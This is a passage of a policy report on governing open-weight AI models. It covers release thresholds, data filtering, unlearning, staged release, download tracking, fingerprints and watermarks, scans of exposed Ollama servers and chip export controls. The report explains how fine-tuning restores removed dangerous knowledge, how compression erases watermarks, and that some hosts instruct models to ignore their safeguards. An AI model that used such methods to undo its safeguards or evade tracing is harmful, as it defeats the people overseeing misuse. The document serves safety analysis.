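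Moonshot uses the more permissive baseline. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. That standard allowed K3.1 Pro to be better at hacking than K3, which Moonshot said it was.

Even a strict baseline moves. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores at most *d* points above the best open-weight model available, which now scores *b*. After *n* releases at the limit, the best open-weight score is

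b + n × d

If *b* is 40 and *d* is 3, ten releases take the score to 70, and no developer has broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually reach High or critical capability in this way, without a clear jump. They recommend also considering absolute risk, which in the example means adding a fixed ceiling on the score. Someone who checks only the latest comparison will miss the gradual increase, which becomes obvious when the new model is compared with the best open-weight model of a year or two before.

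Tse and colleagues also recommend periodic reviews of cumulative trends, but part of their own scheme has the same weakness. They base the amount of testing a model gets on how it compares with the closed frontier. Models above the frontier get the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits, those at the frontier get standardised tests, and those well below it get lighter testing. As the frontier moves up, a model that would have needed an audit last year qualifies for lighter testing this year. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's view that a lag is no reason for complacency, because the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

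### Where to set the threshold

A threshold is a level of risk at which the developer must act, such as by adding safeguards or stopping the release. Tse and colleagues published their framework for open-weight models in November 2026. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, developed it with Z.ai. Z.ai makes the GLM models, so it has an interest in where the thresholds are set. Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions.

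| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where the model runs, under what rules and with what supervision | People can run it anywhere, and no one supervises all the copies |
| Threat source | The people and faults that could cause harm | The developer cannot exclude anyone, and other people's fine-tuning adds unpredictable behaviour |
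| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | The relevant measure is what a well-funded group could get from the weights by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand harm and recover | Defenders get the model too, but may adapt more slowly than attackers |

Under this scheme, a model crosses the threshold when the combined danger from the environment, threat sources and capability exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year and unacceptable another, or safe enough only after hospitals and power companies improve their defences.

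Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, and that test results should trigger action earlier. A company can accept a fairly capable hosted model because its filters and account bans reduce some of the risk. Other safeguards do not make up for a dangerous ability in a downloaded copy, so the risk depends almost entirely on what the model can do.

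They also divide the people who could misuse the model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the model developer's. An ordinary user may be unable to alter a large model, but a professional team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else. They argue that assessing each group separately will therefore underestimate what ordinary users can do.

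The framework sorts releases into green, yellow and red zones. A green model can be released with open weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for altered versions. A yellow model should have a restricted or staged release, and a red model's release should be suspended until it has been evaluated again. If a model is found to be red after publication, only measures outside the model, such as better defences, can help.

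Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the four dimensions and recommend a holistic judgement instead, so two honest reviewers could place the same model in different zones. A developer eager to publish could also overrate resilience, for instance by counting on DNA suppliers to screen their orders when some do not. An outside reviewer can catch this by asking for a list of the defences the decision relies on and checking that each one works today. The framework allows triggers to rise later if open access helps communities find threats and build defences. Supporters and critics of open release disagree mainly about whether that happens fast enough, and the framework does not settle the question.

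### Filtering the training data

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still contains the knowledge needed to answer them. Data filtering keeps that knowledge out of the model by removing documents on a dangerous subject before training.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on versions of the data from which the team had removed text related to biological threats.

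Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A classifier, a small AI model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then selected which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model. The team also tried a blocklist-only filter, which removed every document the first stage caught. They used it on the data for the main phase of training for all the filtered models, and it removed 8.42% of documents, many of them harmless. In a shorter final phase, the blocklist-only filter removed 9.36% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 4.96%.

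The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to biological threats. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard version, so they removed questions that other models could guess. The filtered models scored about chance on a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. Their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

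The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjusting the weights). Scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary text did not restore the missing knowledge.

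This is good evidence that filtering lasts longer than training a model to refuse, but weaker evidence that it would stop a serious attacker. The attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost far less than the million-dollar budget in OpenAI's study, and the models were tiny by 2026 standards.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. In 2025, the researchers played this down, arguing that a person who could find the documents could read them without a model's help. O'Brien withdrew that argument in autumn 2026 in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, saying that AI agents had become so useful that a model could help even someone who already had the documents. He now thinks that filtering alone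 is insufficient for open-weight models, and worries that his paper painted "a too rosy picture".

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this reduction. The two studies may have reached different results because halving a source leaves the model thousands of documents to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove them all. Casper and colleagues note that the details of a filter seem to matter a great deal and that model cards often omit them.

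Developers may discover only at the end of a long training run that their data filter let through material it should have removed, and they would then have to start again. Testing the filter on a small model first would catch some mistakes with less compute, though nobody yet knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. Developers also need to test how the finished model performs when given documents on the missing subject and after fine-tuning on that subject, since an ordinary quiz checks neither.

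### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Thinking Machines argues for filtering papers on dangerous biology out of a model's training data. Much of this biology consists of particular facts, such as which conditions or materials worked in an experiment. A model learns these facts from the papers that report them and would struggle to deduce them. Removing the papers leaves a gap in the model's knowledge without making it noticeably worse at helping with essays or accounting. But Thinking Machines also warns that a capable enough model might work out some of what its developer removed.

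Hacking depends more on general skill. A model that reads code well, notices mistakes and works patiently through a long task has most of what it needs to find security flaws, and programmers pay for these same abilities. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both begin with finding it. Casper and colleagues therefore treat whether filtering can remove hacking ability as an open question. They see better evidence that filtering can remove a whole field of science than that it can remove a narrow topic or change a general tendency, such as toxicity.

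Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most prominent attempt so far to limit an open-weight model's hacking ability by filtering its training material. The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material on hacking from the texts used in mid-training (a phase that follows training on the bulk of the data) and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, but kept material on general programming. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

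The filter roughly doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. A model that succeeds about four times in five is still very useful to an attacker, who can also retry failed attempts. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified these figures when the company announced them. The figures also don't show how much of the lost ability an owner could restore with further training. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot acknowledged the model could still identify security flaws, but claimed it was less capable than other advanced models.

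O'Brien is more hopeful about hacking than this result suggests. In an earlier post, he called the task "plausibly difficult" but added that he had once thought the same about biology.

### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Other protections act on a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Unlearning trains a model to lose its knowledge of a chosen subject while keeping its other knowledge. Circuit breaking, a related method, trains the model so that text on the subject disrupts its internal calculations and it can no longer answer sensibly. In tamper-resistant training, the developer also repeatedly simulates attacks that might restore the unwanted ability, each time adjusting the weights to make the attack less effective.

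None of these methods has held up well. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers broke leading unlearning methods with as few as ten unrelated training examples, which suggests the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned a model on ordinary encyclopedia text, so an owner could remove it by accident, just as they could remove trained refusals.

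Unlike filtering, circuit breaking helped models resist answering biology questions even when they had the relevant abstract. Combining the two gave the best results across most attacks, but every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. They also tried to teach models false biology to confuse attackers. This did no better than filtering alone, and the models often learned more about real biology.

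Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights as the original training did, and nothing in the weights file can stop the owner from adjusting them. If the developer only suppressed harmful knowledge, a little training brings it back. If the developer filtered it out of the training data, the owner has to find suitable data and teach it to the model, which takes longer. In either case, enough training on enough data will succeed. Casper and colleagues conclude that practical protections can only make harmful fine-tuning harder.

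A protection can at most raise the cost of misuse to that of training a new model from scratch. For a frontier model that would be a formidable barrier, but current methods fall far short of it. Only one group has to pay to remove the protection, because it can then post the altered model for everyone else.

A reviewer can learn little from the label "tamper-resistant" unless the developer also states how many training steps, how much data and what kinds of attack the model withstood. Tse and colleagues warn that common tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. A developer may have tuned its defence to the attack it reports, which an outside team can check by choosing different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known tamper-resistant method out of their comparison partly because other researchers had tested it with different attacks and found that it struggled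 against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

A newer idea is to keep selected abilities in separate parts of the model during training and withhold those parts at release. An attacker could not reactivate a part that is missing from the file, though they could still try to train a replacement. So far researchers have shown this method only at small scale.

### Releasing in stages

No test or protection is reliable enough alone, so a developer can open access gradually and watch what happens. The idea goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

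Thinking Machines proposes starting with hosted access for a limited group, so that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic similarly gave its closed model Claude Mythos Preview first to a small group of trusted organisations. The developer can then open the hosted model to the public and monitor how people try to misuse it. It can also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it benefits commercially from this step. Hosted fine-tuning permits more misuse than ordinary hosted access, because customers may train away refusals, but the developer can still watch what they do and shut them out.

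Testing a model through hosted access can make it look safer than it will be once its weights are published. Filters and bans stop some misuse and discourage more, so a low rate of misuse on the developer's servers is a poor guide to what will happen without those safeguards. Blocked requests and banned accounts are more informative than successful attacks, because they show what people would try on their own machines. These records may still miss the people most worried about being logged, who may wait for the weights.

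Developers may also leave too little time between hosted release and publication of the weights. Moonshot opened K3 to hosted users on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, eleven days later. It left the same interval for K3.1 Pro in the autumn. American and British government testers managed a preliminary assessment of K3 during the first interval, with fairly reassuring results. But according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, AISI planned to wait until the weights were public before running the tests it had used on earlier open-weight models. By then the results could not affect the decision to publish. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights came out as promised. Eleven days is also very little time for defenders to repair software. If a developer announces the publication date before testing ends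 and never moves it, the hosted stage probably only delays publication.

Z.ai says it made the release of GLM-5.3 depend on test results. According to its framework with Concordia AI, selected security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This sequence is better than a fixed schedule, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework what result would have stopped the release.

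Vetted downloads are a stage between hosted access and open weights. The developer gives the weights only to people it has approved, such as safety researchers or security companies. They can then examine the weights and fine-tune the model in ways that a hosted service may not allow. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some future models might stay at this stage permanently, available only to verified users with approved purposes, and compare this with restricted medical databases. Unlike a database operator, who can close a user's account, the developer cannot revoke access to a model once a user has downloaded it.

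When a developer shares model weights only with vetted recipients, one careless or dishonest recipient can still make them public. The developer may learn of the leak when a copy appears on a model hub, and a hidden fingerprint unique to each copy might show which recipient's copy it was. Developers can reduce the risk by sharing the weights with fewer people, and can avoid it by having researchers use the model on the developer's machines when their work does not require the weights themselves.

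Thinking Machines says that the stages should not lead automatically to open weights. A developer can stop at hosted access, and a model held back today may become safe enough to publish after defences improve. The company says it has not settled what evidence should justify the next stage or which changes should halt the process, and it plans to publish stop conditions later. If those conditions are written only after the test results are in, a company under pressure to publish can choose ones that its model does not trigger. Developers do sometimes delay a release for safety reasons, as OpenAI did in July 2025 when it postponed gpt-oss for further tests.

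## Tracing models and their use after download

After publication, a developer cannot see who runs its model, but copies still leave traces. Model hubs record downloads. Tests on a model file or on generated text can sometimes identify the original model. Internet scans find machines that their owners have left publicly accessible, and victims of misuse may have logs. All of this evidence is partial, and there is least of it about what happens on private machines.

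### Download counts and gated pages

Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers. A model's page can hold dozens of files, so the company chooses one or a few to represent the model, usually a small settings file, and counts every request for them. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, this includes requests that only retrieve information about the file. A program that checks whether its local copy is up to date can therefore add a download without downloading any weights. Some pages offer a model in several compressed versions, each a single file in the GGUF format. Hugging Face counts requests for every GGUF file on these pages, so someone who copies the whole page adds several downloads.

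The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b that Casper and colleagues reported do not show how many people use the model. If a software company's automated tests download the model 200 times a day, they add 6,000 downloads in a 30-day month. A third-party host may download the model once and serve a million customers. Coworkers can share one copy on an office server, and anyone can pass the file on using a hard disk. The download count can therefore overstate or understate the number of users, and the total alone is not enough to correct for these errors.

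The public download total can also change after the fact. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes all-time counts that appeared to fall from one day to the next. One respondent advised treating the drops as revisions, because outsiders could not tell whether Hugging Face had corrected the figures or made an error.

Comparisons between groups of models are more reliable, as long as the same counting quirks affect all the groups. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, cites research by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese models made up 17.1% of downloads worldwide and American models 15.8%. Two years earlier, the American share was more than 60%. Counting quirks could explain the 1.3-point gap, but they are unlikely to explain the fall in the American share.

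Publishers can buy better data. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a log, sold as an extra on one of the company's business plans, that records the time of each request, the country and region it came from, the software that made it and a hash of the user's account. A hash is a code computed from data, and the same data always gives the same code, so the publisher can recognise a returning user without learning who it is. For visitors who have not logged in, the log has a hash of their internet address instead. This gives only an approximate number of people, because several people in an office may share one address and one laptop may use several. Even so, a regulator would learn much more from this log than from the public count.

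A publisher can also put a gate on a model's Hugging Face page. By default, the gate lets in anyone who agrees to share contact details with the publisher, but the publisher can choose to review each request itself. Hugging Face recommends a gate for models with dual-use concerns, meaning that people could use them for harm as well as for legitimate work. A gate gives the publisher a list of people it can warn about a flaw. But automatic approval doesn't screen users, and neither kind of gate covers copies posted elsewhere or derivative models.

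### Family trees of derivative models

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, used public information on Hugging Face to build family trees for all the models on the site. Their October 2025 snapshot covers 2,142,823 model pages and 1,033,781 links from one model to another. There are fewer than half as many links as pages, so more than half of the pages have no recorded parent. Some of these pages hold original models, but others may hold derivatives whose uploaders never named the source, and the trees don't show which are which.

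The team then followed restrictions on use, such as bans on particular harmful purposes, down the trees. It started from 1,916 original models with such restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants. An automatic classifier looked for restrictions in each model's licence information. In a check against human judgements, 96% of the restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91% of those that existed. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, so after *n* steps it was roughly

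0.5^(n ÷ 1.31)

That gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. After seven steps, only 9% of models had a public record clear enough to show whether any restriction applied. The original terms may still bind the user, but neither the user nor an investigator can find them in the public record.

Merged models are a smaller problem. When only some of the parent models had restrictions, 6.6% of the merged models were released under more permissive terms, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions. Other differences between older and newer pages may explain part of this gap.

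A hub could copy terms from parent to child automatically. Xu, Ye and colleagues found that this would help only with near-complete enforcement, because many family lines have no upstream terms to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare terms would work with moderate enforcement. They also studied PyPI, the main public library of Python software, where packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. Licence terms there did not fade with distance in the same way. The comparison is loose, because the PyPI analysis measures how strict licences are and not whether a restriction is visible, but it suggests that much of the loss on Hugging Face comes from how the site records information. Even with better records, an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin will leave out its parent.

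### Takedowns

Someone has to decide which model pages a hub should remove. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) calls this one of the trickiest problems in platform governance, because an AI system can both contain illegal content and be an open-ended tool. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but has to run a model to learn much about what it does, and the output then depends on the prompt. The thousands of models on Hugging Face labelled as having no refusals are a good example of the problem, since both criminals and security staff have uses for them.

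People also disagree about what takedowns achieve. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban on dangerous open-weight models could work because most people get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a ban can reach. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access on its own moves the problem to places that are less visible and harder to govern. Both effects are likely, since casual users would give up while determined ones would turn to foreign hubs or file-sharing networks whose logs American regulators can't request. A ban would be most effective against models too large for their users' own machines, because those users need a cloud company, and least effective against models small enough to copy onto a memory stick, such as a 16 GB file.

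To remove a model, a hub also has to find its copies. It can compute a hash of the banned file and block any upload with the same hash. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this catches only exact copies. Finding altered copies requires a test that still works after the weights have changed.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint is a feature that ties a model to its source, while a watermark, as used here, marks the model's output. Researchers often call both watermarks, so a claim that a model "has a watermark" needs checking to see which is meant.

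| Method | What the tester needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The suspect file | Any change to the weights |
| Planted behaviour | A way to send the suspect model a prompt | Modifications that train the behaviour away |
| Pattern in the weights | The suspect file | Distillation and some combined modifications |
| Comparison of weights | Both files | Distillation; merged models are difficult |
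| Output watermark added by software | A sample of output | The owner runs other software |
| Output watermark trained into the weights | A sample of output | Common modifications, including compression |

A developer can make a model traceable by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. A tester later sends that prompt to a suspect model and looks for the answer. This can work even when the suspect model runs behind a company's website and the tester has no access to the weights. The developer can instead add a faint pattern of changes across the weights and later check whether it is still there.

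Comparing weights needs no preparation, so it also works on models that are already public. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to a separately trained model. Researchers have used this to reconstruct family trees from weights alone, and others have built statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Casper and colleagues say one such test takes little compute for a single pair of models. But comparing every page in the October 2025 snapshot with one source would take over 2 million tests, and thousands of new models may appear each day.

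An output watermark is a statistical pattern in the text a model generates. In a common design, the software secretly splits the vocabulary in half before choosing each token and slightly favours one half. In 200 tokens of unwatermarked text, about 100 would come from the favoured half, give or take 7. If a tester who knows how the vocabulary was split finds 140, the result is very unlikely to be chance. But the software running the model adds this watermark, and the owner of a private machine can choose software that doesn't. Developers have therefore tried to train the watermark into the model's weights.

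So far, output watermarks have not lasted well. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Gloaguen and others, which found that these watermarks could become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing less important weights). People quantise models simply to make them fit on their hardware. In one large scan of self-hosted models, 72% of the compression formats were 4-bit. Many owners could therefore erase a watermark without knowing it existed.

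Casper and colleagues describe more durable fingerprints, patterns in the weights that withstood removal attempts quite well, but say these remain vulnerable to distillation and to combinations of modifications. Distillation is especially difficult to trace because it doesn't copy the original model's weights. A newer method that compares models' outputs might help with this. No standard benchmark measures how well fingerprints survive realistic sequences of modifications, such as quantisation followed by fine-tuning, so survival rates from different papers are hard to compare.

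A third approach, proof of training, uses cryptography to show how a developer trained a model, for example that the developer left out certain data. It requires too much computing to be practical for large models, and an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin would not supply a proof.

Developers seem to make little use of provenance methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of them. Some developers may use fingerprints without saying so, since a fingerprint that relies on a secret prompt works only while the prompt stays secret. Tse and colleagues consider provenance methods worthwhile even though people can defeat them with some effort, because the methods make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards.

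### Why most matches can be false

When derivatives of a model are rare, even a test with a small error rate can produce mostly false matches. Suppose a hub screens 100,000 models for derivatives of one source model, and 100 of them are derivatives. If the test finds all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, it produces 999 false matches. A flagged model then has only about a 9% chance of being a derivative.

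The general rule is

false alarms per true match = (1 − p) × f ÷ (p × s)

where *p* is the share of screened models that are derivatives, *f* is the share of other models that the test wrongly flags, and *s* is the share of derivatives it catches. A test that misses half of the derivatives doubles the ratio to about 20.

If the hub cut *f* to one error in 10,000, it would get about one false alarm for every ten true matches. It could get the same result by running a second test, also with a 1% error rate, on everything the first one flags, if the two tests' errors are independent. Tests that rely on the same similarities will often make the same mistakes.

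The hub can also screen only models with the same layer sizes as the source, of which perhaps one in ten will be derivatives. The original test would then give 100 true matches and 9 false alarms for every 1,000 models screened. A match is also more reliable when an investigator already has reason to suspect a particular model. A match in a broad sweep should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal, which would mostly affect innocent uploaders.

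### Scanning the internet for self-hosted models

Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that passes requests from other software to the model. A normal installation accepts requests only from the same machine. The owner can open it to other devices by changing one setting, and the standard setup for Docker, a popular way to install server software, does so automatically. Ollama has no built-in password. Once it is open to other devices, anyone on the internet can find the machine and use the model unless a firewall blocks access.

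*Silent Brothers* reports the best-known search for such machines. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, carried it out with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days they recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026), covering the study in January, put China's share at a little over 30%.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, ran a separate scan every day for a year, up to February 13, 2026, missing only three days. They tried every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. Where they found Ollama, they checked its version and which models it had. They found it at 152,137 addresses over the year, but at only 16,059 on the last day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, though some of this turnover may be the same machines returning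 under new addresses. The figure of 175,000 is likewise a total over many months, so the number of hosts open at any one time was probably in the low tens of thousands.

Most of these machines ran models well short of the frontier. SentinelLABS found that the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26% of hosts. The most frequent model in the year-long scan had 135 million parameters. Nearly half of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study could let the model operate other software, which makes an open host more dangerous to its owner. At least 201 hosts, about 0.1%, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher because the scan could read only the instructions that were visible on a host.

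The two studies disagree about how many of the hosts are in homes. SentinelLABS placed 56% on fixed telephone and broadband networks under one classification, but only 32% on telecom and residential networks under another. Xu, Li and colleagues checked the names attached to the hosts' addresses and found that about 10% had home or telecom names, though 57% had no name. Many of the rest are in data centres, so a count of exposed Ollama hosts is a poor estimate of private hardware.

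SentinelLABS's tools could not classify the type of network for nearly a fifth of the infrastructure. SentinelLABS calls this share anonymous, which overstates the problem, because the year-long scan identified the network operator for 99.5% of addresses. An operator can often work out which customer had an address, although an investigator may need a court order to get the name.

The scans miss any machine behind a firewall or an ordinary home router, which normally blocks requests that nobody inside asked for. Xu, Li and colleagues say the scans also miss machines behind a login page, those on the newer IPv6 address system and those where the owner changed Ollama's usual port, the numbered channel on which it listens. Neither study covers programs other than Ollama. The machines found therefore belong to owners who were careless or wanted to be public. They will not include a well-run hospital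 server or a careful criminal's machine. Nobody knows what share of all private machines the scans find, so the count can't be reliably scaled up.

Scans are more useful for reducing exposure. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of observations in the year-long scan, and they could warn their customers. The scan also found that few owners installed fixes. For five known security flaws in Ollama, at most 2.9% of the addresses with an affected version had upgraded by the end of the year. The true rate may be higher, because many other addresses disappeared from the scan and some of those systems may have moved to new addresses with newer software. Even so, the low rate is discouraging for any plan that relies on owners to replace a flawed model.

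### Evidence from victims, investigators and suppliers

When someone uses a private model to cause harm, the first evidence often comes from the victim. A company's logs record which addresses connected to its systems, when, and what commands arrived, but rarely which model wrote the commands. Investigators may infer from an attack's speed or volume that AI was used. CrowdStrike went further and tied the October 2026 espionage campaign to ARTEX and DeepSeek, but left it unclear who ran the model.

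Machines left open to the internet make tracing harder. SentinelLABS warns that attackers could send malicious traffic through exposed Ollama hosts on home connections, which websites tend to trust. The victim's log would then show the household's address instead of the attacker's, though the household had only left a setting open. Strangers can also use such a host to write phishing messages at the owner's expense.

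Threat-intelligence reports by security firms and AI companies combine many such cases. They are good evidence of how people misuse models but weak evidence of how often, because each firm sees mainly its own customers and chooses what to publish. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models also study abuse of similar hosted models, watch altered versions on public hubs and share early warnings. If people keep asking hosted models for help with one kind of attack, others are probably asking private copies for the same thing.

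Incident databases, such as the public AI Incident Database, collect reports of harm involving AI. A case is included only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI and reports it. Misuse on private hardware can be missed at any of these steps, and a rise in entries may only mean that more people are reporting. Reports would be much more useful if they recorded the exact model and version, whether it ran on private hardware or a hosted service, and how the investigator established this. If police or a security firm recovered the weights file and nobody had altered it, its hash would identify the release.

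According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects publishers of the riskiest open-weight models to track and report serious incidents. But Özcan and colleagues note that the Code also acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after release, and encourages these developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users. In practice, a developer can report mostly what others tell it, but it can at least publish an address for reports alongside the weights and pass on what it receives.

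Suppliers may be better placed to prevent physical harm than anyone who monitors the model. A person who gets dangerous instructions from a private model still has to buy materials or equipment, and suppliers can screen orders and question unusual ones, as some DNA companies do. Screening works regardless of which model the buyer used, if any. It doesn't help when the materials are ordinary household goods, and it helps little against hacking, which requires few special purchases.

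### Offline machines and the cost of watching them

A 32-billion-parameter model can run on a gaming PC with no internet connection. A model hub may have a record of the download, unless the owner got the file from a friend. A shop may have a record of selling the graphics card, but it sells many such cards to people who play games, and the owner's electricity use would look like theirs. None of these records shows what the owner asks the model. Running a trillion-parameter model leaves more evidence because it requires data-centre chips and the power and cooling to run them.

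The owner becomes easier to detect when the model's output leaves the machine, for example as a published image or an attack on someone's network. Police who then have grounds for a search can seize the computer, and may find the weights file and saved conversations if the owner has not deleted or encrypted them. This kind of investigation intrudes on one suspect at a time, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm.

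Earlier warning would require watching people who are not suspects. Hubs could demand proof of identity for every download, but they would then have a list of everyone who took a sensitive model, including journalists and safety researchers. Governments could require software such as Ollama to report how people use it, but people who run models locally for privacy would lose that privacy. The requirement would also miss many of its intended targets, because Ollama's code is public and a person planning harm could run a version without the reporting.

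Monitoring people can also produce far more false alarms than real detections. If one user in 10,000 were planning serious harm, and a monitoring system caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, it would flag about ten innocent people for each real threat. Each false alarm could lead an official to read someone's private conversations with a model on their own computer.

Researchers who need only totals can limit the intrusion on privacy. Xu, Li and colleagues sent no prompts to the machines they found, published only aggregate figures and kept the addresses private. Controls on individual machines need stronger limits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* favours moving governance to the hardware, but only with safeguards against censorship and political repression. Several countries would have to agree before anyone activated a restriction, a log would record every action,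 independent groups would audit the system, and its legal authority would expire unless renewed. Monitoring software would need similar limits, because a record of what people ask models on their own computers could help a government find dissidents as easily as criminals.

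## Limiting access to chips and rented computing

Copying a weights file costs almost nothing, but running a large model takes chips that few companies make and that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Governments can therefore try to control who gets computing power even after a model's weights are public. A few countries also hold most of that power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Epoch AI figures from 2025 that put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China.

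Authorities can act when chips cross a border, when someone sells them, when a data centre installs them, or when a company rents them out.

| Control | What it can reveal | What acting on it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Buyer, destination, product and quantity, before shipment | Officials refuse the sale or attach conditions |
| Checks by sellers and resellers | The buyer's owners and sometimes the buyer's own customers | The seller gives up the sale, or officials later prove that it should have |
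| Data-centre reports | How many chips a site has and how much power it uses | Inspectors connect those figures to particular customers |
| Customer checks at rental firms | Who pays, for how many chips and for how long | The firm refuses the customer or cuts off access |

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on applications for export licences, which permit particular sales abroad. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the policy it adopted in January 2026 for selling NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China, under which BIS considers each application separately and an independent laboratory in the United States must first test the product. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen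 its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give BIS lists of intended remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Once the chips have been exported, BIS has less control and depends heavily on the buyer to keep its promises.

Sellers often know more about a buyer than a licensing officer does, but they also want the sale. In July 2025, BIS fined Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, $95 million for selling to a Chinese military university through an alias. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the real buyer was, and some of the equipment was on the university's campus. The violations ended in September 2020, nearly five years before the penalty. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing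 equipment, paid about $252 million in February 2026 for shipments to China in 2021 and 2022. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. Neither case involved AI chips, but both suggest how long enforcement can take. Fines this large should worry a company with a large American business, but a shell company that closes after one delivery has much less to lose.

Regular reports could help officials notice a suspicious pattern sooner. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these must include the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, any further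 users, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. Malaysia plans to collect reports from data centres too. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that they would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Comparing the two sets of reports could expose chips that a supplier sent but no data centre received, though someone would have to make the comparison and then visit the site.

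A firm that rents out chips can act fastest because it can disconnect a customer the same day. It knows the size and duration of every order, and a large order from an unknown company is an obvious reason to ask questions. But the customer usually controls the software on a rented machine, so the firm may not know which model is running or why. A customer can also split an order between accounts or rent through a middleman.

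### The US rule of November 2026

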